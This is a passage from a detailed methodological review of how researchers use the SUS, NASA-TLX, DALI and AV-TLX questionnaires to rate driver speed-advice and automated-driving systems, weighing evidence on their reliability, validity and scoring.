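Brooke described the SUS as robust and reliable in the original chapter but gave few figures to support this. The main one was that the ten statements correlated with one another at between 0.7 and 0.9 when 20 of his colleagues used them to rate a very easy program and a nearly impossible one. But almost any sensible question would separate two such programs.

Later researchers ran the missing tests. Lewis (2018), in *The System Usability Scale*, reviewed them and strongly recommended the SUS, despite having developed a rival questionnaire at IBM. However, Lewis wrote or co-wrote 7 of the 18 studies in the review's main table of evidence on the English version, and so is not a neutral judge.

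The usual measure of reliability in this research is coefficient alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items vary together. Developers generally want at least 0.70. In the studies that Lewis reviewed, alpha for the SUS ranged from 0.83 to 0.97 and averaged about 0.91. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* (Lewis and Sauro, 2017) likewise reports an alpha at or just above 0.90.

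*An Empirical Evaluation of the System Usability Scale* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2008) presents the data that did most to establish the SUS. According to Lewis, Bangor and his colleagues had used the form for almost ten years in more than 200 studies, and they analysed 2,324 completed questionnaires, for which alpha was 0.91. Average scores differed significantly between six types of interface, such as websites and cell phones, and in one case study they changed sensibly as a product went through development. The individual statements correlated with one another at only 0.34 to 0.69, less than in Brooke's test, probably because most real products lie between very easy and impossible to use.

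A high alpha shows that the ten answers have something in common, but not what it is. If drivers who enjoyed the simulator agreed with every favourable statement and disagreed with every unfavourable one, alpha would be high even if the form had measured only their mood. Researchers therefore also compare SUS scores with other measures. The table gives correlations from Lewis's review and the shared variation, which is the square of each correlation.

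| SUS compared with | Correlation | Shared variation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMUX, a four-item usability questionnaire | 0.74 to 0.96 | 55% to 92% | 151 to 618 per study |
| One rating from "worst imaginable" to "best imaginable" | 0.82 | 67% | almost 1,000 |
| Likelihood of recommending the product | 0.62 | 39% | 2,201 |
| Success at the tasks | 0.22 to 0.50 | 5% to 25% | 18 to 471 per study |

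SUS scores agree closely with other ways of asking people whether a product is easy to use, but much less with whether people managed to do what they were trying to do. Brooke accepted in the retrospective that the scores correlate only modestly with task performance.

Lewis's essay *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* gives more weight to the link between opinions and performance. It answers Noam Tractinsky, who had argued that usability is too mixed a concept to be scientifically useful. One review had found an average correlation of about 0.2 between opinions and performance across a wide range of research, while another had found 0.44 to 0.60 in industrial usability tests. Lewis relied on the industrial tests, and in 325 cases from 13 of them, completion, speed, errors and opinions tended to improve together. Lewis's explanation was that people who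 use a well-designed system finish their tasks quickly, notice this and are satisfied.

That explanation depends on people being able to see how well they did. An office worker can see whether a letter has printed. A driver on a five-minute simulated drive can see whether the car matched the recommended speed, but has little idea whether the advice smoothed the traffic behind or made a crash slightly more likely. The link between opinion and performance should therefore be weaker for driving advice than for office software, and weakest for rare events such as crashes.

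### Small samples

Most studies of driving advice involve few people, so the SUS's reputation for working with small samples matters. That reputation rests largely on a 2004 experiment by Tullis and Stetson, which Lewis describes. In the experiment, 123 Fidelity employees carried out two tasks on two websites and rated the sites, each person using one of five questionnaires. People clearly preferred one of the sites. Tullis and Stetson then drew random subsamples and checked how often these led to the same conclusion as the full sample. With the SUS, subsamples of 8 people reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, and subsamples of 12 did so every time. With three of the other questionnaires, even subsamples of 14 did so only in the low to mid 70s percent of the time.

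The SUS did better than its rivals on the same problem in the experiment, but the 100% figure overstates its reliability. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 25 people, so a subsample of 12 was half of the group whose result it had to match. The number of people a study needs also depends on how big the difference is. If the gap between a driver's SUS scores for two advisers varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher would need about 10 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 15 points, about 70 for a gap of 5 and more than 400 for a gap of 2.

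This fits the speed-advice results. A study of 16 drivers could easily detect the 23-point SUS gap between the shortest and longest holds, but it could show almost nothing about the gap of about 2 points between the three policy types. Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting*, proposed rules for reporting the uncertainty of small-sample SUS scores, since researchers usually give just the average.

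Researchers can also drop one SUS statement that doesn't fit without changing the average score much. Lewis and Jeff Sauro dropped each statement in turn from 9,156 completed questionnaires and rescaled the remaining nine by multiplying their points by 100/36. The average score always stayed within one point of the full version. For a speed adviser, a researcher could leave out the statement about needing technical help. The driver in the earlier example, who scored 80, would then score 77.8, compared with 75 if the driver had marked the middle of the scale for that statement. Dropping several statements at once is riskier, because as of 2018 no one had tested every pair.

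### Acceptance and continued use

Defenders also argue that, after the trial, advice helps only if drivers leave it switched on and pay attention to it. Many drivers do neither with the assistance they already have. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) gives the figure in its title. Autohaus' *Allianz Umfrage* reports a survey by the insurer Allianz in which one in two truck drivers switched assistance systems off. In a survey of 1,350 British drivers, covered in Auto24's *Какие функции водители никогда не включают в своем автомобиле* (2026), 25.9% of those whose cars had adaptive cruise control never used it. These are news reports of what drivers said about themselves, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but all three describe drivers leaving assistance unused.

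The closest case to speed advice is intelligent speed assistance, which the European Union requires in new cars. When the car exceeds the speed limit, the system can sound a warning, push back through the accelerator pedal or limit acceleration, but the driver can override it. *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reports that some drivers find it irritating and turn it off. Regulators can make manufacturers install such a system, but they have much less control over whether drivers follow it.

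*Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, considers driver assistance critical but flawed and has promised to improve it. Drivers' annoyance can be a sign that a system is making mistakes. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports a study in which false alarms reduced drivers' acceptance of assistance systems, so a poor questionnaire rating may be the first evidence of a technical fault.

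A simple calculation shows why acceptance matters so much:

Total benefit = benefit per trip with the adviser on × share of trips with it on

Suppose that adviser A cuts delays by 10% on trips when drivers use it, but they find it tiring and use it on only 20% of trips. Adviser B cuts delays by 5% when used, and drivers use it on 80% of trips. Across all trips, A cuts delays by 2% and B by 4%. A researcher who looked only at traffic flow during the trial would choose A, even though B cuts delays more once drivers are free to turn the adviser off.

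The two questionnaires bear on the second term. In the first SUS item, people rate how much they agree that they would like to use the system frequently. In the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that supports the connection, people's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. In a study of PowerPoint users that Lewis's essay describes, SUS scores and ratings of usefulness together explained 72% of the variance in ratings of overall experience and 67% in likelihood of recommending the program. But these outcomes were also ratings, by the same people, of a program they already used. The results show that people's opinions about a product are correlated, and leave open whether a rating predicts what people do with it months later.

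In the speed-advice study, the SUS and the question about future use ranked the three hold lengths in the same order. This supports using the SUS to rank designs by how acceptable they are, but not using one score to decide that a design is acceptable, since drivers were lukewarm even about the top-ranked advisers.

Trials are also short. Brooke reports that Sauro found that SUS scores given after five or six seconds with a system resembled those given after extended use but differed from those given after about ten minutes. Nobody had explained why. Lewis found that scores depend on how much experience people have with a product and advises researchers to control for it. A rating after a five-minute drive might therefore change once the novelty or initial confusion has worn off.

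A more serious limit of the argument from use is that the benefit per trip can be negative if the advice makes driving less safe. If adviser B shortened the gaps between cars enough to cause extra crashes, its popularity would expose drivers to that risk on 80% of trips instead of 20%. Drivers use an adviser more when they rate it well, which increases whatever benefit or harm it does. Neither questionnaire measures whether the adviser is safe. Brooke's earlier work on industrial faults and medical decisions is a better model for testing safety.

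If people who feel overloaded drop tasks, as Hart and Staveland argue, people who feel that the car has everything under control may take on new ones. Interia's *Systemy wsparcia miały pomagać* reports a survey by the insurer AXA in which 48% of the youngest drivers, and 63% of young men, said they had done something else at the wheel while counting on assistance systems. Such drivers might well give the system good ratings on both questionnaires.

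## The case that the scores do not measure what they name

The defence of the questionnaires assumes that workload exists and that the TLX measures it. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) doubt both in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*. They reviewed the theory of mental workload, checked how researchers in human-computer interaction use the form, and ran an experiment. They then asked their field to reconsider the TLX as its default questionnaire.

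### What workload means

In a review that Babaei and colleagues cite, Longo and colleagues counted 68 definitions of mental workload. Some describe what the task demands, some the effort a person puts in, and some compare the time a task needs with the time available. The same drive can therefore have different workloads under different definitions. An adviser that issues a new speed every five seconds places the same demand on every driver, but a driver who ignores it puts no effort into it.

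*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) points out that the two most-cited works on workload define it differently. Hart and Staveland define it as a cost to the person. Wickens and colleagues compare the mental resources a task requires with the most the person can supply. The second definition has a natural danger point, where the task requires more than the driver has, whereas a cost can keep rising without reaching such a point.

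The critics' main complaint is that different measures of workload don't agree with one another. If they did, people might be able to trust them without agreeing on what workload is. People used thermometers long before physicists settled what heat was, and they could trust them because different thermometers gave much the same reading.

### How researchers use the form

Babaei and colleagues searched the CHI conference proceedings from 1981 to 2020 and found 311 full papers in which researchers measured mental workload. Of the 270 published from 2011 onwards, all but two used the TLX. Babaei and colleagues closely read a random sample of 75 papers, but one gave no details of its TLX results, which leaves 74.

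| What the researchers did | Papers out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Stated that they used the raw average | 14 |
| Stated that they used the weighted score | 2 |
| Stated whether people answered on paper, a computer or another device | 5 |
| Changed the number of points on the scales | 14 |
| Added subscales of their own, such as satisfaction or annoyance | 5 |
| Compared the subscales without calculating an overall score | 20 |
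| Used only some of the six subscales | 6 |

In 58 of the 74 papers, the researchers did not state which formula they used. They also used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured, including "cognitive load" and "task difficulty". A sample this size can be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the counts show which mistakes are common but only roughly how common they are.

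Most of these are mistakes by researchers who use the TLX, and better reporting would fix them. They still affect what a reader can conclude, as with the unstated TLX scale in the speed-advice papers.

### An experiment with a one-key keyboard

Babaei and colleagues recruited 100 people online to type sentences using only the spacebar, and kept the data from 98 of them. Four tiles on the screen lit up in turn, three with groups of letters and one for a space, and the person pressed the bar when the right one was lit. Software then guessed the word. Each tile stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version.

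Each person used only one version but typed with it twice, once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one. After each round of typing, they filled in the raw TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ). The MRQ has 17 items on how heavily a task used particular abilities, such as short-term memory or recognising spoken words. It is based on the theory that people have several separate pools of attention, which would explain why drivers can listen to directions more easily than read them.

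| | Raw TLX, 0 to 100 | MRQ, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, easy version | 52 | 1.42 |
| Average, hard version | 48 | 1.56 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with typing speed | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Coefficient alpha | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Neither questionnaire detected the difference between the versions, and the average TLX score was slightly higher for the easy one. Their scores correlated at only 0.23, so they shared about 5% of their variation. In the TLX's favor, its items were consistent enough with one another, and the memory task beforehand did not affect the typing ratings, which averaged 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one.

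The failure to detect difficulty is weaker evidence against the TLX than it seems, because the hard version may not have been much harder. To confirm that it was harder, the researchers counted how many tiles lit up for each character typed, and found 5.64 in the easy version and 11.81 in the hard one. But the tiles in the hard version changed twice as fast, so people would see about twice as many even if they typed at the same pace. They did type at nearly the same pace, taking about 5.6 seconds per character in the easy version and 5.9 in the hard one. The tile count therefore does not show that the hard version was much harder.

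The design also differs from the usual study of driving advice, because each participant tried only one version and could not compare the two. Babaei and colleagues accept that this makes the scales less sensitive. The MRQ is not an ideal standard of comparison, because several of its items, such as recognising faces or judging shapes by touch, have nothing to do with pressing a spacebar. The low correlation shows that the two forms measure different things, but not which of them is wrong. The researchers caution that a single experiment cannot invalidate a scale.

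### A real quantity or a summary

Psychologists distinguish two things a word like "workload" might refer to. A hypothetical construct, such as creativity, is something real that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from its effects. An intervening variable is only a convenient summary. Babaei and colleagues give the example of hunger, if the word is shorthand for the fact that going hours without food leads people to eat more.

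The choice changes what a TLX score means. When Hasan and colleagues lengthened the hold from 5 to 10 seconds, the average score fell. If workload is a hypothetical construct, the drivers had less of something that exists apart from the form, and other measures of it, such as their heart rate or their reactions to a second task, should have improved too. If workload is an intervening variable, the lower score means only that the drivers gave lower marks on the form, and experiments would have to show whether anything else improved.

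Babaei and colleagues say that most researchers treat workload as a hypothetical construct. They think the low correlation between their two questionnaires counts against this view, but they do not reach a conclusion because there is evidence for both positions.

### Measures that fail to agree

Matthews and colleagues reason that if workload were a single quantity, harder tasks would raise it. The increase would affect people's ratings, their bodies and their performance on a second task, so all three kinds of measure should change together.

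The scores often do not measure what they name. In a 2015 study by Gerald Matthews and others, workload ratings and readings from five kinds of physiological sensor were all largely independent of one another. In four simulations of jobs such as running a nuclear plant and controlling unmanned vehicles, harder conditions always raised the ratings and at least one physiological measure, but which physiological measure rose depended on the job. Researchers usually take a steadier heartbeat as a sign of high workload, yet in some of these studies the heartbeat became more variable as the task got harder.

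Matthews also compiled TLX results from seven groups of 101 to 342 people doing tasks that demand attention. Overall workload correlated significantly with worse performance on only four of ten measures, and the strongest correlation was 0.35. People's ratings of their own performance correlated significantly with seven of the ten. In simulated driving, both correlations between overall workload and performance were close to zero.

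Matthews and colleagues considered whether bad instruments could explain why the measures disagree. Sensors pick up movement and stress as well as mental effort, and people are poor judges of their own minds. The researchers expect better instruments to improve agreement, but not enough to make the measures interchangeable.

The ten correlations compare different people, and people use the numbers on a rating scale very differently. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may be better when researchers follow the same person from one condition to another, as most studies of advice do. So the evidence is strong against using TLX scores to compare different drivers' workload, but weaker against using them to rank several advisers that each driver has tried.

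The same paper suggests that if ratings don't reflect a quantity in the brain, they may reflect how people judge themselves and their situation, including their feelings about whether the work is fair or worthwhile. An employee might resent a high workload as exploitation or take pride in it. By the same reasoning, two drivers who put equal effort into using a speed adviser could rate it differently because one thinks smoothing traffic is worth the trouble.

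### What the weights can express

Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, found that anyone who answers the 15 paired choices consistently must end up with weights of 33%, 27%, 20%, 13%, 7% and 0%. Consistent answers put the six subscales in a strict order, so the top one wins five comparisons, the next wins four, and so on.

The invented driver who scored 58.0 earlier was consistent in this way. Suppose this driver felt that mental demand accounted for 80% of the workload and the other five subscales shared the rest equally. The score should then be 64.4, but no set of choices can give mental demand more than a third of the weight.

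The procedure does not allow ties either. Drivers who think effort, frustration and time pressure matter equally can give them equal weights only by contradicting themselves, for example by picking effort over frustration, frustration over time pressure, and time pressure over effort. If five subscales matter equally and the sixth matters slightly less, the sixth gets a weight of zero. Virtanen and colleagues recommend other methods, which they demonstrated with fighter pilots in simulated air combat. In the simplest, the person gives 100 points to the most important subscale and up to 100 to each of the others.

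The raw average avoids the paired choices, but Virtanen and colleagues think it is justified only when researchers already know that the six subscales matter about equally, which is unlikely in a car. Babaei and colleagues prefer the raw average. They cite Nygren (1991), who found that the drop in disagreement between raters that Hart and Staveland reported came from averaging several ratings, not from the weights.

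Weighting the ratings can change a TLX score considerably. In a small study, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025, *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*) had people answer a question about a chart and rate the task on the TLX. Seven people followed the full procedure, and their weighted score was 65.29, but the raw average of the same ratings was 51.81. Ten others, who gave ratings without weights, averaged 50. Comparing the 65 with the 50 would suggest that the first group found the task much harder, although the two groups' ratings were similar.

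Seven people are too few to establish the typical gap between raw and weighted scores, but the largest possible gap is 30 points. A driver who marks 100 on the three most heavily weighted subscales and 0 on the others scores 50 on the raw TLX and 80 on the weighted version. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the weights because they show what made the task demanding for each person. That is a good reason to collect and report the weights, but not to trust the single weighted score.

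### Averages of uneven steps

Averaging ratings makes sense only if the steps between them are equal. Babaei and colleagues report that Estes (2015) found an S-shaped relationship between ratings and workload. Near the ends of the scale, a small change in rating reflects a large change in workload. A task rated 80 is therefore not a third more work than a task rated 60, and averages can rank two advisers in the wrong order.

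In the table's example, two drivers rate the effort of using advisers A and B, and an invented S-shaped curve converts each rating into underlying effort.

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A, rating | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Adviser B, rating | 25 | 90 | 57.5 |
| Adviser A, underlying effort | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Adviser B, underlying effort | 28 | 94 | 61 |

The ratings make adviser B look less tiring, but it is more tiring on the underlying scale. Driver 2's rating of 90 stands for much more effort than a 30-point gap from 60 suggests.

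*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) recounts the rules that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up in 1946 for which statistics suit which scales. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so researchers may report a median but not an average. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the steps are equal, so averages are allowed.

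*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) tested what kind of scale the TLX has. It found that in most situations researchers can treat each subscale as an interval scale when they analyse a group, but only as an ordinal scale when they analyse an individual. The paper concluded that both ways of combining the subscales, weighted and raw, are meaningless, and it recommends analysing the six ratings separately.

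A conclusion is "meaningless", in the technical sense used here, if it can change when someone rewrites the numbers in an equally legitimate way. Suppose a driver rates adviser A at 60 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and adviser B at 40 and 45. The totals are 90 and 85, so B seems easier. But nothing fixes how much frustration one point stands for, so a researcher could just as well double the frustration ratings, much as a temperature change of one degree Celsius can be written as 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. The totals then become 120 and 130, and A seems easier.

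This objection matters only when the subscales rank the advisers differently. If one adviser gets lower ratings than another on all six, stretching the scales cannot reverse the result. The total is least reliable when low demands come with high frustration, as may have happened with the base policy in the speed-advice study.

Critics also disagree about whether to calculate an overall score. Babaei and colleagues consider it essential when comparing workload, while Bolton and colleagues advise against it. Some statisticians reject Stevens's rules. De Winter retells a satire by the psychologist Frederic Lord (1953), in which a professor sells numbers for football shirts from a machine. The numbers are only labels, yet a statistician uses their average to prove that someone tampered with the machine, on the grounds that "numbers don't remember where they came from". An average can answer a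 useful question even when Stevens's rules forbid averaging, as long as the question is about the numbers themselves.

### The reversed performance scale

NASA's manual warned in 1986 about the confusing direction of the performance scale, and De Winter lists it among several problems that had gone uncorrected since then. *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, confirmed that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

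These errors don't cancel out, because they are largest when drivers do well. Suppose 4 of 16 drivers read the line backwards. If an adviser helps everyone do well, these four should mark 10 but mark 90, which raises each of their raw TLX scores by 13.3 points and the group average by 3.3. If an adviser leaves everyone in the middle, they mark 50 either way and the average does not change, so the mistake counts against the better adviser. If the scores in the speed-advice study did run to 20, the policy types were only about 5 points apart, so an error of this size could matter.

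Ratings on the misread scale tracked real performance best in the results that Matthews compiled, so dropping the scale would discard useful information.

### What the SUS leaves out

Critics of the System Usability Scale have asked whether its ten items measure one thing or two. The usual test is factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Bangor and colleagues found one group. Lewis and Sauro then reported two in 2009, with items 4 and 10 measuring how easy a system is to learn and the other eight measuring usability. If the two groups were scored separately, the invented driver who scored 80 would get 87.5 for learning and 78.1 for usability.

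Other researchers could not reproduce the split. In 2017 Lewis and Sauro analysed more than 9,000 questionnaires and found two different groups, the five favourable statements and the five unfavourable ones. They concluded that the wording caused this grouping and that it had little practical interest, and they recommended reporting only the total. The dispute has mostly ended in favour of one score, but that does not show whether the items cover what matters in an adviser.

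Five of the ten items on the System Usability Scale (2, 3, 5, 6 and 8) are about whether the system is complex, easy to use, well integrated, inconsistent or cumbersome. Three more (4, 7 and 10) are about learning it. Item 1 is about wanting to use it often, and item 9 is about feeling confident. No item covers whether the advice was correct, came in time or was safe to follow.

Item 9 of the System Usability Scale, on confidence, comes closest to measuring whether advice is correct, but drivers can feel confident while following bad advice, as happens with overreliance. Item 6, on inconsistency, could give the worse adviser a better score, because an adviser that responds to changing traffic may seem less consistent than one that always recommends the same bad speed.

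Drivers who notice that the advice is dangerous have few places to record it. If the driver who scored 80 saw the same display but thought that its recommendations would cause a crash, they might strongly disagree that they want to use the system and that they feel confident using it. If they left the other eight answers unchanged, their score would still be 65.

The two questionnaires may also overlap more than their names suggest. Across the nine speed advisers, average TLX and SUS scores correlate at −0.92, so ranking the advisers by either score gives almost the same order. However, three studies of web design by Longo and colleagues, which Babaei and colleagues cite, concluded that workload and usability are independent. Longer holds may have made the advice both less demanding and more usable. But the drivers filled in both forms together after each drive, and a general liking or dislike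 of the adviser would produce the same pattern.

### A score as a defined operation

De Winter accepts that workload may not be a real quantity but offers a way to keep using the scores. The idea comes from a dispute in the 1930s, when a British committee of physicists and psychologists considered whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that nobody could, because two sensations cannot be added together as two lengths can. Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's main target, replied that measuring means assigning numbers by a consistent rule.

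The statistician David Hand later described all measurement as falling between two extremes. At the representational end, numbers reflect relations between real things, as lengths and weights do. At the operational end, the measurement procedure defines what the number means, and the number is justified by what it predicts. For example, Hand says a quality-of-life questionnaire might help to predict suicide even if "quality of life" is not a single thing inside a person. De Winter puts workload near the operational end, which implies that a TLX score is defined by the procedure for giving people the form.

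This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can define workload, but it means researchers can no longer treat a lower score as proof that an adviser has reduced some load inside the driver. Matthews and colleagues, whose paper de Winter co-wrote, accept that on this view human-factors researchers could drop the word "workload" altogether.

Operationalism also makes careless administration more serious. If the procedure defines the quantity, then the raw TLX, the weighted TLX and a version with seven-point scales measure three different quantities. An operationalist cannot treat them as rough measures of the same thing, as someone who believes workload exists independently of the procedure can. A paper that omits the procedure therefore has not defined what it measured.

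The most important test of the scores now is whether they predict something. The TLX has a modest record on this. Its scores had a correlation of −0.23 with typing speed in the experiment by Babaei and colleagues, and it succeeded in four of the ten results that Matthews compiled. Its popularity is not a sign of success either. De Winter found 2,966 documents from 2009 to 2012 that mentioned the TLX, against 219 for a rival, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique. He thinks this is most likely because a well-known scale attracts more users, since other questionnaires had done as well or better in some comparisons.

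A workload score may predict most when it disagrees with performance. De Winter reproduces a scheme by Peter Hancock (1996) in which a falling workload rating probably means the person has become more skilled if performance holds steady, but may mean the person has given up if performance also falls. For a speed adviser, a falling TLX score and a growing gap between the advised and actual speeds would suggest that the driver had stopped following the advice. Researchers can test that prediction without settling whether workload exists, but they need a record of how each driver responded to each recommendation.

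## Questionnaires written for driving and automation

Some researchers think that asking drivers about workload and usability makes sense but that the standard forms have the wrong questions. A driver may struggle with a navigation aid because the screen is hard to read or because the spoken instructions come too late, and either problem could produce a high mental demand rating on the TLX. These researchers have kept the ratings and rewritten the questions, first for drivers using dashboard devices and more recently for people in self-driving cars.

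### The Driving Activity Load Index

Annie Pauzié of INRETS, a French transport research institute, and colleagues developed the Driving Activity Load Index (DALI) from the TLX in the 1990s. Researchers usually cite Pauzié's 2008 article on it. Pauzié, Manzano and Dapzol explain in *Driver's Behavior and Workload Assessment for New In-Vehicle Technologies Design* that the developers asked experts which factors create mental workload for people who use a phone, a radio or a driving aid at the wheel. DALI has six subscales: effort of attention, visual demand, auditory demand, temporal demand, interference (how far another activity disturbs the driving) and situational stress.

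Of these, only temporal demand comes straight from the TLX. Pauzié and colleagues dropped physical demand because experienced drivers control a modern car almost automatically and with little force. They wanted to rate looking and thinking separately, which the TLX combines under mental demand. They dropped performance because researchers can measure it, and because drivers' ratings of their own success also reflect things like self-esteem.

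The DALI omits the performance scale, which some people read backwards, so a good performance rating can't lower the workload score of an exhausting drive. But in the results that Matthews compiled, performance ratings tracked real performance best, so a researcher who uses the DALI needs a good record of the driving itself.

The DALI is scored like the weighted TLX, including the 15 paired choices, so it has the same limit that Virtanen and colleagues found on how much weight a driver can give to one factor.

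For AIDE, a European research project, Pauzié and colleagues tested the form on real roads with four drives designed to differ in workload. On the two easy drives, people followed a guidance system or a human co-pilot. On the two hard ones, they found their own way after studying a paper map or dealt with a complicated on-board device that displayed several messages. Overall scores differed significantly between the four drives. The subscale scores also fit the tasks, since the paper-map drive was hard overall but had very low auditory demand. The guidance system was no more demanding than the co-pilot on attention, vision or hearing, although drivers found it slightly more stressful.

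These differences were so large that almost any sensible question would distinguish driving with a friendly co-pilot from driving with a memorised map. The paper also reports no TLX ratings from the same drives. The test is therefore good evidence that the DALI works, but not that it works better than the TLX, which it was meant to improve.

An earlier study of a navigation aid, discussed in Pauzié and Pachiaudi's *Subjective evaluation of the mental workload in the driving context*, makes a better case for separate subscales. Drivers gave high ratings for auditory demand, and the researchers found that the spoken instructions were badly timed for the manoeuvres. The DALI has therefore already helped to expose a fault in human-in-the-loop advice. The same paper discusses a study of hands-free phones, in which the biggest increases were in interference and auditory demand.

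### DALI ratings and eye movements

In *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, Bend, Gödker and colleagues (2026) checked the DALI against the eye movements of 50 people in a driving simulator. Another 55 people took part, but the researchers could not use their data, mostly because the first eye-tracker kept failing. Each person drove a set of easy road sections and a set of hard ones, with sharper turns and more to deal with, and filled in the DALI after each set on scales from 0 to 5.

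The average rating rose from 1.7 on the easy sections to 2.1 on the hard ones. On the hard sections, drivers also looked at each point for longer (341 milliseconds against 327), blinked less often and had wider pupils.

The measures agreed poorly about individual drivers, which the averages don't show. The researchers calculated how much each measure changed for each driver between the easy and hard sections, then correlated the changes.

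| Change in eye measure | Correlation with change in DALI |
|---|---|
| Time spent on each point | −0.29 |
| Number of points per minute | 0.25 |
| Blinks per minute | 0.11 |
| Pupil width | −0.05 |
| Length of each blink | 0.04 |

Only the first correlation is significant. It amounts to about 8% shared variation, and its direction is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Drivers whose workload ratings rose most tended to have smaller increases, or decreases, in the time they spent on each point.

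Bend and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of load. Crowded scenes make people glance around faster, whereas hard thinking makes them look at each point for longer. On this account, the DALI mainly measures how crowded the scene is. This is plausible because the DALI has its own rating of visual demand, but the experiment did not vary crowding and thinking separately. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the five correlations were real, the probability that at least one would reach the 0.05 level could be as high as 23%.

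The near-zero correlation with pupil width is not strong evidence against the DALI either, because the researchers did not control the lighting, which also changes pupil width. They conclude that the DALI and the TLX are not interchangeable, but they based this on comparisons with other people's experiments, because their own drivers never filled in the TLX.

### AV-TLX

A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions. The person may then read or watch a film but must take over when the car requests it. The DALI has no questions about handing over control. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025) wrote a questionnaire for these cars, which they present in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*. They describe the DALI score as a plain average of the ratings, although the DALI's developers weight them, so readers of DALI studies also need to check which formula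 the researchers used.

To write the new form, Mosaferchi and colleagues collected factors from earlier research, sorted them into eight subscales with the help of seven experts, and drafted 23 questions. Nine experts then judged the questions, partly by a measure called the content validity ratio:

Content validity ratio = (experts who call the question necessary − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

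The researchers set the minimum at 0.78. With nine experts, at least eight must call a question necessary, since (8 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5 = 0.78. The final form has 19 questions.

| Subscale | Questions | An example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 2 | Taking back control was uncomfortable |
| Frustration | 2 | Repeated requests to take over were a burden |
| Personal performance | 2 | Took back control without mental strain |
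| Contextual stress | 3 | Bad weather or a complex road added load |
| Temporal demand | 1 | Enough time to take over reduced load |
| Visual, vocal and tactile demand | 4 | Information on the displays was demanding |
| High-level perceptual demand | 2 | Transparent decisions by the car reduced load |
| Safety concerns | 3 | Being unaware of the situation made taking over harder |

People answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven questions concern taking over and 13 concern automated driving, with one question in both groups. Researchers can score the groups separately, which is the form's best feature. A drive that is restful for ten minutes and then frantic for ten seconds would get a moderate score on a single scale, which would hide the danger.

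The published scoring marks, however, could easily lead two research groups to score the same answers in opposite directions. Most of the questions marked for reversal describe a burden. Reversing only those answers produces a scale on which a high score means low workload, yet the paper treats a high score as high workload. One favourable question, about the car's spoken messages, is also marked for reversal, although the other favourable questions aren't.

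Many of the questions require people to explain their workload as well as rate it. Someone who disagrees that the car's transparency reduced their mental load might mean that the car was not transparent, that its transparency made no difference, or that they had little load to reduce.

### Testing AV-TLX

Mosaferchi and colleagues tested the form on 25 students at the University of Salerno, only two of whom had used an automated vehicle on real roads. Each student spent 15 minutes in a driving simulator, with three automated stages and three manual ones. During the automated stages, they worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. After leaving the simulator, they filled in AV-TLX, then the TLX.

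Coefficient alpha for the new form was 0.86. The researchers then compared its scores with those from the raw TLX.

| Comparison between AV-TLX and the TLX | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall scores | 0.6 |
| Physical demand | 0.58 |
| Frustration | 0.59 |
| Performance | 0.001 |
| Temporal demand | 0.004 |

The overall correlation means that the two forms share about 36% of their variation. With only 25 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8. The students also filled in both forms within minutes of each other, so their mood after the session could have raised the correlation.

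Mosaferchi and colleagues argue that the two forms disagree on performance and time pressure because their subscales cover different things. The TLX asks about time pressure over the whole drive, while AV-TLX asks only whether there was enough time to take over. This explanation is reasonable, but they also count agreement between the forms as evidence that AV-TLX measures workload. If agreement supports AV-TLX and disagreement shows that it covers something new, no result could have counted against it.

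Comparing the questionnaire with another kind of measure, such as how quickly and smoothly each student took over, could settle this. The paper reports no comparison with driving performance or any other measure of load.

The test also can't show whether scores rise when the task gets harder, because everyone did the same drive and rated it once, after all six stages. Students got 30 seconds' notice before the first takeover, 5 seconds before the second and a minute before the third. They gave only one answer about whether they had enough time, so the results don't show whether 5 seconds was too short.

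The researchers also treat the average score as evidence for the form. Students averaged 3.17 out of 7, which they convert to about 45 out of 100 and compare with 41.8 on the TLX. But the lowest possible answer is 1, so the proper conversion is (3.17 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 36 out of 100. Even similar averages would not show that the two forms measure the same thing.

### Usability and acceptance

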